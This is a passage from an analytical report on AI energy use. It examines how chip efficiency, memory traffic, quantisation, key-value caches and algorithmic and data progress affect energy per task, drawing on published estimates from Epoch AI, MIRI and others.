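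If "performance" means the speed at which a model produces tokens, the method is less circular, but the estimates would still depend on the assumption that closed models turn electricity into tokens about as efficiently as open models of similar speed. If a leading developer found a way to run its models at the same speed on a tenth of the power, CLEER would not detect it, though an early-warning indicator should. The Sustainable AI Group reports no meaningful relationship between release date and energy, but the method could produce that result even if closed models were becoming more efficient.

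CLEER also assigns every model the same number of tokens, so its estimates miss differences in how much models write. In Yang and Armour's tests, the wordier setups used 6 to 14 times as many tokens as the terser ones.

The group designed CLEER so that real measurements can replace its estimates. The group's chief executive, Boris Gamazaychikov, told Heatmap News that developers who think the figures are wrong should publish data to prove it. To help with forecasting, the data would need to include joules per token and tokens per task for each model, under stated conditions. Until developers release such data, anyone testing whether energy predicts capability will have to use open models.

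## What specialised chips and memory contribute

Developers rarely disclose how much energy their models use, but chip makers publish the speed and rated power of most chips they sell. Outsiders can therefore track how hardware affects energy per task even when the model is closed. The 40% yearly gain mentioned earlier comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Meta's MTIA was the most efficient in 16-bit arithmetic, at up to 2.1 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, 1.5 times the figure for Nvidia's H100. For a broader set of GPUs, Epoch AI found a gain of only 26% a year.

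Figures for the annual gain in chip efficiency range from under 30% to over 70% when they include chips from 2024 to 2026. They differ mainly because newer chips can use numbers with fewer bits, and only some of the figures count this as a gain in efficiency.

### Cheaper arithmetic

A transistor uses energy each time it switches, and a smaller one uses less because it has less electric charge to move. Until the mid-2000s, each generation of smaller transistors also ran at a lower voltage, which saved even more energy. Voltages have fallen much more slowly since then, so designers increasingly rely on circuits that do only what AI needs.

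AI mostly needs matrix multiplication. A general-purpose circuit fetches an instruction and its inputs for every few operations. A matrix unit is a grid of multipliers in which each number passes from one multiplier to the next, so a single fetch serves many multiplications. On Nvidia's A100, a 16-bit operation costs 0.70 picojoules in a matrix unit and about 13 in a general-purpose unit, according to measurements that Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TokenJoule*, use to model the energy of AI systems. (A picojoule is 10⁻¹² joules, so one picojoule per FLOP is the same as one joule per trillion FLOP.)

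Shorter numbers save energy too. A floating-point number uses some bits for its size and others for its digits, and the circuit that multiplies the digits grows roughly with the square of the number of digit bits. The standard 16-bit format has 5 bits for size and 10 for digits. Google's TPUs use 8 and 7 because neural networks need range more than precision, as Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026) explain in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*. Ironwood, Google's 2025 chip, does twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Nvidia's newest chips also calculate with 4-bit numbers.

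Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *To Store or To Regenerate?*, divided the rated power of Nvidia's data-centre chips by their speed. The last column below follows from their figures:

| Chip | Year | Joules per trillion 16-bit FLOP | Yearly efficiency gain since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 14.14 | |
| A100 | 2020 | 1.28 | 82% |
| B200 | 2024 | 0.44 | 31% |

Zheng and colleagues fit a trend to all the chips in their data and find that energy per operation fell 31% a year, an annual efficiency gain of about 45%. The early years raise that average a great deal because they include a one-time improvement, Nvidia's addition of matrix units in 2017. The annual efficiency gain since 2020 is 31%, which is probably a better guide to the next few years.

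Data on Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, also suggest a slower rate. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, found that 8-bit arithmetic per watt improved by 47% from Hopper (the H100's generation) to Blackwell (the B200's), and by 83% from Blackwell to Rubin, according to gu-log's *NVIDIA's Compute Magic* (2026). Although the second gain was larger, the combined improvement was 2.7-fold in about four years, or 28% a year.

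Energy per operation, measured at the shortest number format each chip supports, fell 42% a year, an efficiency gain of about 72% a year. This pace can't last, because going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings, and two more would reduce a number to a single bit. Shorter formats also account for part of the gain in Google's own figures. Jouppi and colleagues report that peak performance per watt rose 29-fold between 2017 and 2025, but they compare 16-bit arithmetic on the first chip with 8-bit arithmetic on the last. With 16 bits throughout, the gain is about 15-fold, or 40% a year.

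Peak figures also overstate the gain in practice. From Google's TPU v5p to Ironwood, peak performance per watt rose 5.6-fold, but carbon emissions from the electricity used for each operation actually performed fell only about 3.7-fold.

### Fetching a number costs more than multiplying it

A chip uses energy to charge the wires that carry data, and longer wires take more. The main memory of an AI chip is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the processor. Even over that short distance, moving data costs far more than calculating with it. Karfakis and colleagues use these figures for the A100:

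| Operation | Energy |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit FLOP in a matrix unit | 0.70 pJ |
| Reading a byte from memory next to the arithmetic units | 13 pJ |
| Reading a byte from the chip's shared cache | 38 pJ |
| Sending a byte to another GPU | 64 pJ |
| Reading a byte from HBM | 105 pJ |

About 65% of the energy of a read from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) goes to moving the data through the GPU itself, so better memory chips alone would leave most of that energy use unchanged.

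On the newer H100, a FLOP uses 0.52 picojoules and reading a byte from HBM uses about 93, according to *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026). From one chip to the next, the energy per FLOP fell 26%, but the energy per byte read fell only 11%. A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes, so fetching it uses 187 picojoules, about 180 times as much as the multiplication and addition done with it.

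The same ratio explains why serving many people at once helps so much. Take the 20-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, running on an H100:

| Users sharing each fetch | Fetching, per token | Arithmetic, per token | Share spent on fetching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 J | 0.02 J | 99% |
| 30 | 0.12 J | 0.02 J | 86% |
| 180 | 0.02 J | 0.02 J | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.004 J | 0.02 J | 15% |

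Real savings are smaller than those in the table, which leaves out the power a chip draws when idle and the memory each conversation needs for itself. At 64 users, the table's method predicts a 47-fold saving, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured a 12-fold saving with a smaller model on a B200. The table also understates the arithmetic done for a single user. Matrix units work on blocks of fixed size, so when there is only one token to process, the chip fills the rest of the block with zeros and multiplies those too. In tests on an A100 with small batches, Karfakis and colleagues found that the chip performed up to 64 times as many operations as necessary.

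When many calculations reuse the same data, as in training, arithmetic uses most of the energy. *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) reports that data movement took only 17.9% of the energy when a B200 multiplied two 8-bit matrices, each with 8,192 rows and columns. Reducing that share was still worthwhile, because large multiplications push the chip to its power limit of 1,000 watts and force it to slow down, so any energy saved lets it run faster. Liu and colleagues rewrote the program to move less data. Their version took 0.6% more clock cycles than the best one in Nvidia's library, but it used 5.6% less energy and finished about 5% sooner.

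Memory bandwidth limits speed too, and Nvidia has raised it to 22 terabytes per second in Rubin, 2.8 times as much as in Blackwell. But the arithmetic units have also kept getting faster. By Nvidia's figures, Rubin peaks at 50 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 4-bit numbers. To keep its arithmetic units busy, it would have to use each 4-bit parameter it reads from memory for about 570 tokens, compared with about 300 for an H100 using 16-bit parameters. Arithmetic speed has also grown faster than memory bandwidth in Google's TPUs, with 16-bit arithmetic per chip up 50-fold since 2017 and bandwidth up tenfold.

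The energy identity in the first section multiplies running time by a chip's power, which can give a very rough estimate. Karfakis and colleagues found that jobs with running times within 10% of each other on an A100 differed up to 6.6-fold in energy use.

### Storing parameters in fewer bits

The simplest way to move less data is to store each parameter in fewer bits. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 50 gigabytes at 4 bits. For a single user on H100s, going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the energy used to fetch the parameters from about 19 joules per token to 4.7.

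Using fewer bits also reduces the number of chips the model needs. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the 16-bit version needs at least three, while the 4-bit version fits on one. Spreading a model over several chips uses extra energy because the chips have to exchange results. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) reports tests in which energy use barely changed when a small Llama model ran on two GPUs instead of one, but rose significantly when it ran on more.

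A model can lose accuracy when its parameters are rounded to 4 bits, as Qwen3-14B did in tests by Saad-Falcon and colleagues. A forecaster who tracks energy at a fixed score can't count all of the 3.2-fold energy saving in that test as progress, because recovering the 5.5 points lost might require a somewhat larger model. Nvidia says Rubin's 4-bit arithmetic preserves accuracy, but its description of the chip includes no test scores to support this.

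### The key-value cache

For every token in the conversation so far, a model also stores two lists of numbers per layer, called keys and values, so that it does not have to compute them again. Together they form the key-value cache. The model reads the whole cache to produce each new token, so each token takes more energy as the conversation gets longer.

Suppose the 100-billion-parameter model has 80 layers and stores 1,024 keys and 1,024 values per token in each. At two bytes per number, one token takes up about 330 kilobytes, and a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes up 33 gigabytes. Users can share the model's parameters but not their conversations. If a chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, as Rubin does, and the parameters take up 50, the rest has room for seven such conversations:

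| | 16-bit cache | 4-bit cache |
|---|---|---|
| Cache per conversation | 33 GB | 8 GB |
| Conversations that fit | 7 | 29 |
| Reading the cache, per token | 3.1 J | 0.8 J |
| Reading the parameters, per token | 0.7 J | 0.2 J |
| Total | 3.7 J | 0.9 J |

The energy figures use the H100's energy per byte, so Rubin's would probably be somewhat lower. A 4-bit cache reduces the data read for each conversation and lets more conversations share the parameters. Reading the cache still takes most of the energy in both columns, so storing the parameters in even fewer bits would save little energy.

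Developers can also shrink the cache by designing models whose parts share keys and values, or by dropping old tokens. Each method discards information, and the loss could matter more in long tasks, where the model rereads the compressed cache thousands of times. Rubin reduces the work in a related step by keeping only two of every four scores the model uses to decide which earlier tokens matter. Nvidia calls this safe but again gives no accuracy figure.

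The cache matters more as people move from chatbots to agents. *The real energy use of agentic AI* (Skeptical Science, 2026) reports that one of its contributors used 3.2 billion tokens with a coding agent in eight weeks. The vast majority came from the agent rereading its own context, and only about 0.4% were text it wrote. Measurements of energy per token that use short questions will miss most of this rereading.

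### Why makers claim tenfold gains

Rubin does 83% more arithmetic per watt than Blackwell, yet Nvidia says Rubin produces up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt. Nvidia claims up to 30 times as many on a SemiAnalysis benchmark that replays recorded sessions of a coding agent, although SemiAnalysis has yet to review the result. The cloud company CoreWeave, an Nvidia partner, also reported a tenfold gain in early runs with the DeepSeek-R1 model, according to SiliconANGLE.

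These numbers can all be accurate. The 30-fold figure applies when every user receives 160 tokens per second. A system that can barely reach that speed must serve very few users at a time, so each fetch of the parameters is shared among very few tokens and efficiency falls sharply. A newer system has spare capacity at the same speed. If users accepted slower answers, the gap would probably be much smaller.

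The size of the model matters in the same way. Nvidia reports that its Blackwell-generation GB300 system delivers up to 15 times the throughput per megawatt of an older eight-GPU H200 server on a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, and up to 80 times on one with 2.8 trillion. At 4 bits per parameter, the larger model takes up 1.4 terabytes, but the H200 server has only about 1.1 terabytes of memory. The older system presumably had to split the model across several servers linked by slower connections.

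Better cooling contributes a small gain. Nvidia's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* puts a building's total energy use at 1.25 times that of its computing equipment for Blackwell systems and 1.1 times for Rubin, which would cut total energy by 12%. The same article claims a million-fold gain in throughput per megawatt over six generations of chips. In Zheng and colleagues' figures, 16-bit arithmetic improved 32-fold from the P100 to the B200, so most of a million-fold gain would have to come from shorter number formats, memory, connections between chips and software.

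It is hard to say how much of such a gain comes from the hardware. Karfakis and colleagues simulated doubling the memory, the bandwidth or the arithmetic speed of a cluster of A100s. No upgrade saved more than 6% of the energy with the software settings unchanged, but the savings reached 31% when they also searched for the best new settings. Extra memory helped most in training. For generating text, faster arithmetic saved more (31%) than faster memory (26%), because the cluster already had enough memory for larger batches and faster arithmetic let it run them without making users wait too long. So a new chip may not deliver its full benefit until programmers have adapted to it.

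### Chips for inference and chips for one model

Some companies build chips mainly for running models. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested one of these, SambaNova's SN40L, alongside Nvidia's B200 and Apple's M4 Max. With the same models, the SN40L achieved 6.5 to 7.4 times as much accuracy per joule as the M4 Max, and the B200 achieved 1.6 to 2.3 times as much. The SN40L was therefore about three to four times as efficient as the B200 on this measure. But they mostly ran one query at a time, so the advantage might shrink in a busy data centre.

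Nvidia has started to sell inference chips too. Its LPX racks work alongside Rubin GPUs, and both kinds of chip compute parts of every layer for each token, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia says Vera Rubin opens Agentic AI frontier*. Nvidia claims up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt for the combination and up to 10 times for Rubin alone.

Specialised chips also look good value. According to Epoch AI, Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times as much peak performance per dollar as an H100, while Nvidia's GB300 delivers 2.3 times as much. However, Epoch AI bases the TPU figure on what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and the Nvidia figures on what customers pay, which includes a large profit margin.

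A specialised chip can lose its value if AI developers change their methods. Jouppi and colleagues say it takes two to three years to design, make and deploy one. In 2016, simple networks called multilayer perceptrons made up 61% of Google's neural-network workload. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017 and made up 21% of the workload by early 2019 and 74% in 2026. A chip that could only run the networks of 2016 would have been close to useless within a few years. Google's TPUs stayed useful because they speed up matrix multiplication, which both the old and new networks use. Google also found a new use for a part it had built for recommendation systems.

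The most extreme design would build one model's parameters permanently into the circuits. The chip would not have to fetch them, which for a single user could save most of the 99% of energy that fetching takes in the table above. But the chip would become obsolete along with its model. In Saad-Falcon and colleagues' comparison, the 2025 model succeeded about three times as often as the 2023 one. A company that had started designing a chip around the 2023 model would have received the chip at about the time the 2025 model came out. These chips make more sense for jobs where an old model stays good enough, such as transcribing speech, so they are more likely to spread existing abilities cheaply than to advance the frontier.

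### Physical limits and memory supply

Current technology still has room to improve. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) describes a target range for future hardware of roughly 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation. Nvidia's B200 uses about 440 femtojoules for a 16-bit operation. If efficiency keeps improving by 31% a year, as it has since 2020, Nvidia's chips would reach 100 femtojoules around 2030 and one femtojoule in the late 2040s. The lower end of the range roughly matches Cannell's estimate of 6,000 electronvolts (about one femtojoule) for an 8-bit multiplication, and is still far above the Landauer limit.

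Data movement offers less room for energy savings. If Cannell is right that sending a bit one millimetre takes 10 to 100 femtojoules, sending it three centimetres takes 0.3 to 3 picojoules. An H100 already uses 11.7 picojoules to read a bit from HBM. Bigger savings would require moving data a shorter distance, for example by stacking memory directly on top of the processor.

Memory supply is a more immediate constraint than physics. HBM is made of DRAM, the working memory of computers, so AI chips depend on the same factory capacity as servers, laptops and phones. Wccftech has reported a DRAM shortage stretching towards 2027, with AI agents pushing the memory attached to server processors up to 400 gigabytes, four times the present amount. A shortage makes designs that need more memory more expensive and favours anyone who can store a model in 50 gigabytes instead of 200, though it doesn't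 change how much energy a memory read takes.

It could also push designers towards memory that uses more energy. Karfakis and colleagues compared HBM with GDDR7, the memory used in graphics cards. GDDR7 can be mounted further from the processor and in larger amounts, but reading a bit from it takes 18.5 picojoules, compared with 13.1 for HBM. In their simulation, a system with HBM produced only 12–15% more tokens per joule when each user received more than 20 tokens per second. Switching to GDDR7 would therefore set efficiency back by at most several months of normal progress.

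### How far ahead forecasters can see

Forecasters get more notice of changes in chips than in any other part of capability per joule. Chips take two to three years to go from design to deployment, so many of those that companies will install in 2028 are already in development. Chipmakers also announce their plans early, partly to give customers time to prepare buildings and power. Nvidia, for example, announced Rubin in 2024 for release in 2026.

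The improvement is uneven, though. Google's peak performance per watt rose only 6% between its 2021 and 2023 training chips, then 5.6-fold by 2025. Epoch AI found a similar pattern in purchases, where computing performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. By its figures, Blackwell made up about 20% of spending at the end of 2024 and 79% a year later. A forecaster could have anticipated this jump from the release dates, but not by extending the recent trend.

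The average efficiency of all installed chips changes more slowly than that of new purchases, because companies keep running the old ones.

Chips are unlikely to provide a surprise signal about AI progress, because anyone can look up most of this in advance and a careful forecast will already include it. They are more useful for working out what else has changed. Suppose the energy needed to reach a fixed score halves in a year while chips become 35% more efficient. On a logarithmic scale, the chips account for about 43% of the fall, and a forecaster has to look for the rest in the models and how operators serve them.

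## How fast better algorithms and data cut the compute needed

Any part of the fall in energy that chips don't explain has to come from software, meaning training methods, model designs, data and the way operators run the finished model. Researchers express software progress in training as a multiple, so progress of 3× a year means developers need a third as much training compute as a year earlier to reach the same performance. Published estimates range from 1.1× to 300× a year when their error bars are included, according to Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a newsletter post from Epoch AI.

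### Two ways to estimate the rate

The simpler method is to pick a score, find the least training compute any model had used to reach it by each date, and measure how fast that minimum falls. If the minimum is 10²⁴ FLOP and a new model lowers it to 10²³ eighteen months later, the compute needed has fallen by a factor of about 4.6 a year.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, published an estimate of this kind for models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of widely used benchmarks, and fits a separate trend line for the compute needed to reach each of several scores. The median reduction was 16× a year. A mean weighted by the author's judgement was about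 60×.

Each line is fitted to only a few models, so one odd model can distort it. For example, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach one of the score levels, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with a much lower compute estimate, though algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week. The line at that level implies that the compute needed fell by roughly 30,000× a year, and it stays very steep even without Grok 3. Ho regards figures like this as dubious outliers and would look at the median instead.

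The other method fits a formula to many models at once. Ho and colleagues used

**C = k × ln F + b**

where C is a model's capability, on the scale that became the ECI, and F is its training compute. The constant k is the gain in capability from more compute when the training recipe stays the same, and b measures how good the recipe is. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the four models in each generation differ in size but share algorithms and data. Once k is known, any other model's score and compute give its b. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With an average k of 0.168, the yearly gain is e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6×.

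The result depends heavily on k. Using only the Llama 2 models gives 4× a year, and using only the Llama 3.1 models gives 20×. The full range is 1× (no progress) to 50×.

The older figure of about 3× a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical paper that Ho also led. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months between 2012 and 2023. But its formula assumed that software quality depends only on the date, so that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho calls Whitfill's argument a potentially devastating rebuttal.

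### Why the estimates differ

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* makes a direct comparison possible, because it applies both methods to one set of models from late 2022 to early 2025. The yearly rates below are approximate and spread each gain over the period it covers:

| Method | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model, all developers | 7.5× | about 3.5× |
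| Cheapest model at a fixed score, major developers | 50× | about 6× |
| Cheapest model at a fixed score, all developers | about 8,000× | about 60× |

A formula fitted to hundreds of models describes the typical one. The model that needs the least compute to reach a given score is an outlier by definition, and a more extreme one as researchers search through more models. Efficiency varies widely even within one company. The same paper finds that, after allowing for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency turn compute into scores 41 times more efficiently than models at the 10th.

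The estimates also count different things. The older 3× covers only pretraining, whereas MIRI's figure and Ho's newest one include the later stages that teach a model to reason. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, which MIRI included. Reasoning models complicate the comparison because they reach higher scores partly by writing more tokens. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the switch to reasoning was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. The extra tokens take more energy each time someone uses the model, which offsets some of that saving.

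Ho's best guess is that the compute needed falls 10× a year, counting all stages of training, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. After considering other evidence, MIRI estimates 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. The intervals overlap so much that the two estimates hardly disagree. As a check, Ho compares OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, with its gpt-oss-20b, from 2025. The two models took about the same compute to train, but the newer one does much better on a broad multiple-choice exam, which implies a reduction of 2× to 5× a year.

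The faster figures measure catch-up progress and are a poor guide to how quickly better software raises the frontier.

### Gains that grow with scale

If efficiency improved 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho finds this hard to believe, since the two models have fairly similar designs. One possible explanation is that some improvements save proportionally more compute in larger training runs.

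Gundlach and colleagues looked for such improvements by training small models with old and new methods. Their baseline was the LSTM, a leading design for language models before the Transformer. In the revised version of their paper, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 29 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶, up from 6.3 and 26 in the first version. Improvements to the Transformer since 2017, by contrast, helped about equally at every size tested. The gains also overlapped, so all the tested changes since the LSTM together gave only 7.9×, compared with the 21.7× predicted by multiplying their separate gains.

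The researchers then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable training run in 2023:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
| From LSTM to early Transformer | 352× |
| Better balance between model size and training text | 3.7× |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

The first two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The second corrected an influential 2020 rule that had led developers to build models too large for the amount of text they trained on. In 2022, DeepMind researchers showed with a model called Chinchilla that parameters and training text should grow at the same rate.

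The total depends on a long extrapolation. All the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figure lies about five factors of ten beyond the data. The two measured points suggest that the Transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold with each factor of ten in compute, which multiplies it by 80 over five factors of ten. Growth of 2-fold would multiply it by only 32. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs could reduce the Transformer's advantage. The first version of the paper gave a total of more than 20,000× at 10²³ FLOP, close to the 22,000× in Ho's 2024 paper. The revised total is much lower, though it is also for a smaller run.

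If gains grow with scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which algorithm is used as the baseline. Suppose developers train larger and larger Transformers without changing the design. Their efficiency rises about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because each larger run widens the gap, but stays flat relative to an ordinary Transformer.

Much of what forecasters record as better software is then an effect of larger training runs, so efficiency and compute are not rival predictors. Using the first version's figures, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that efficiency rose about 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have risen only 155-fold, with a doubling time of about 13 months instead of 7. Larger runs also make new methods easier to discover, since a method that barely beats a well-tuned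 alternative in a small experiment may win easily in a large one.

A forecaster who already tracks compute should therefore expect less new information from efficiency than the raw rates suggest. A slowdown in compute would also slow efficiency gains.

The share of progress that depends on scale could be even larger than Gundlach and colleagues estimate. They assign a fixed 2× gain to mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of a model's parameters for each token. Forethought cites two studies in which this gain grows with compute. It is 7× at 10²² FLOP in one study and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other.

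But neither larger scale nor the switch from LSTMs explains the difference between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, since both are Transformers with similar training compute. Ho also points out that capabilities rose in the year before the post without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

### Better data, distillation and training to the test

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) is the best-known argument that most of the gains credited to algorithms came from better data. Developers used to train on largely unfiltered web pages. They now filter and rewrite text, generate more of it with other models, and pay experts to write examples of the tasks they care about. Millidge also sees signs that algorithms have recently begun to contribute more, including new designs for attention, the part of the model that uses information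 from earlier tokens, and methods that make reinforcement learning work.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published model recipe and one public text collection, trained small models on the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer text cut the compute needed 12-fold, and newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Changing both at once cut it about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57× a year. As with the changes since the LSTM, multiplying the separate gains overstates the combined one, giving 44-fold.

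The result may not hold for large models. Patel and Han suggest that small models benefit more from careful selection because they have little capacity to waste on bad text, whereas large models need so much text that strict filtering can hurt them. In a study that Gundlach and colleagues cite, most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. Patel and Han also think better recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that an experiment with small models can't measure.

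Distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's outputs, is another way to improve the data. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and took 3% of the computation used to train the teacher. (The 3% does not include training the teacher itself.)

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason that models of a given quality have become cheaper to run. He doubts that the core learning methods have improved rapidly, and estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, they have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. Programmers can also tune software to particular chips, but those savings are limited because utilisation can't exceed 100%.

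As a sanity check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs about $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes guesses that this 600-fold saving is the product of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning methods, 2.5× from tuning to the hardware and 8× from better data. Without the cheaper hardware, the saving is 100-fold in seven years, or about 1.9× a year.

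Several readers disagreed. One listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. Partly in response, Byrnes raised his estimate for learning methods from 3–5× to 10×. A member of Gundlach's team replied that these techniques came after mid-2023, when the period covered by their paper ends. The same reader noted that utilisation in large training runs had stayed between 30% and 55% since 2019. Byrnes accepted this as evidence that much of the tuning only keeps up with faster chips and larger clusters.

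Another reader argued that distillation can cut the compute needed only once, because after every developer has adopted it, small models should improve only as fast as the large models they learn from. Byrnes replied that one developer might distil a large model into 100 billion parameters, and another might later distil a better large model into 40 billion. The two small models may get the same score, but the later one takes less compute to run. The reader agreed that this could happen. So each new frontier model can reduce the compute needed for older abilities even if distillation never improves.

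This argument is partly about labels. When a model generates its own training problems and learns from its successes, the gain comes from both the data and the algorithm that produced it, and nobody can cleanly separate their contributions. For a forecast, it matters more whether the gains can continue. Most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, so the gains from better selection must eventually run out. Distillation can keep producing gains only as long as somebody trains better teacher models.

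Some of the measured progress may also come from developers training models so narrowly for well-known benchmarks that scores rise more than usefulness. Ho thinks this justifies only slightly more scepticism about the fastest estimates, because models do generalise to some extent. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* reports results that hint at such targeting. On a set of hard maths problems, the efficiency gain shared by all developers was 11× instead of 7.5×, and the gap between the most and least efficient models was 186× instead of 41×. Some developers may have worked harder on maths, and the models may really be better at it. But a forecaster who used only maths scores would overestimate how fast the compute needed for other abilities is falling.

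### From training compute to running costs

Energy per task depends on inference, and savings in training compute don't carry over to it one for one. If parameters and training text grow at the same rate, training compute rises with the square of the number of parameters, while compute per token rises only in proportion to it. A tenfold cut in training compute therefore reduces the arithmetic per token by √10, or about 3.2-fold. On this reasoning, Ho's 10× a year for training becomes about 3× for inference, and MIRI's 16× and 60× become 4× and 8×. (Developers often train small models on much more text than this balance implies, so the conversion is rough.)

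Price data give a similar figure. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimates how quickly the price of running a whole benchmark fell at a constant score between April 2024 and November 2025. It calculates that price by multiplying each model's token price by the number of tokens the model used. Among the models that offered the best value, the price fell about 5× a year on graduate-level science questions and about 12× a year on competition maths. The paper summarises the trend as 5× to 10× a year.

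To estimate how much of this came from algorithms, they looked at open models. Any company can host these, so competition should keep profit margins low. Prices for the best-value open models fell about 4.6× a year, and dividing by the improvement in hardware prices leaves about 3.2× a year. They compared this with the 3.1× that Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute to better models, but that figure is a rise in accuracy over two years, not a yearly saving.

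The result also depends on which models are included. Across all open models, including poor-value ones, prices fell only about 1.2× a year at a given science score and 2.7× at a given maths score, before adjusting for hardware. The 90% interval for science runs from 0.6× to 2.4×, so those prices may not have fallen.

Rates also differ by level of performance. Prices fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest band of science scores and 1.7 in the lowest. The price of running whichever model held the record rose 3× to 18× a year, because record-setting models were larger and wrote more. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that these costs may not last, since any given ability soon gets cheaper. For 2025 and 2026, Zhu estimates that prices at constant quality halve each year, a much slower decline than 5× to 10×.

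Price is a poor stand-in for energy because it can change when energy use doesn't. A provider with a large profit margin, for example, can halve its price without using less energy. Gundlach and colleagues found a sudden drop in the price of reaching mid-range scores, with no matching drop for open models, and they suspect competition caused it. Electricity is also a small part of the cost. If it makes up 10% of the cost of an answer, halving the energy lowers the cost by only 5%.

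A rough energy estimate can use chip efficiency instead of hardware prices. Multiplying the 3.2× yearly gain from algorithms by the 1.3× to 1.4× yearly gain in chip efficiency suggests that the energy needed for a fixed score fell a little over 4× a year. On this estimate, software accounts for about four fifths of the fall on a logarithmic scale. This assumes that the whole 3.2× left after the hardware adjustment was a real saving in computation, and price data aren't enough to confirm this.

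### Memory and the densing law

The "densing law" describes an even faster fall in the number of parameters a model needs. Researchers at Tsinghua University and their colleagues define

**density = parameters a reference model would need for the same score ÷ parameters the model has**

"Densing Law of LLMs" measures a model's density by dividing the size of the reference model that would match its benchmark scores by the model's actual size. The matching size comes from a curve fitted to the scores of a set of reference models. If a model with 4 billion parameters scores as well as a reference model with 12 billion, its density is 3. The paper found that the density of the best open models doubled about every 3.5 months. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score would fall about elevenfold each year.

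A Tsinghua University team credits the rise in density to better model designs, training algorithms and data. The team also releases small models, so it has a stake in the measure. Density can also rise simply because a developer trains a small model on more text, which saves memory and energy when the model is used but increases training compute.

The stated rate, a halving every 3.5 months, looks too fast for some of the examples used to illustrate it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) describes the law as meaning that a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on general tests. That is a tenfold reduction in parameter count in three years, or a halving every 11 months. At the stated rate, the reduction over three years would have been more than 1,000-fold.

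Small models have clearly improved, though. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that the best score on the Artificial Analysis index among open models a MacBook Pro could run rose from 10 to 47 in 24 months.

Li's main argument is that reasoning can be compressed into fewer parameters but factual knowledge can't. A model can't infer the year an obscure museum opened, so it has to store it. Storing one of about 500 plausible years takes 9 bits, and experiments suggest that models store 2 to 4 bits of knowledge per parameter. A billion such facts would therefore take roughly 2 to 5 billion parameters, however well the model is trained.

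To test this, Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Among 93 open models of known size, the number of parameters explained 91% of the variation in scores. Li also checked whether newer models knew more than older ones of the same size. Across 100 models with known release dates, scores rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, compared with the 1.29 points predicted by the densing law. The measured increase was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

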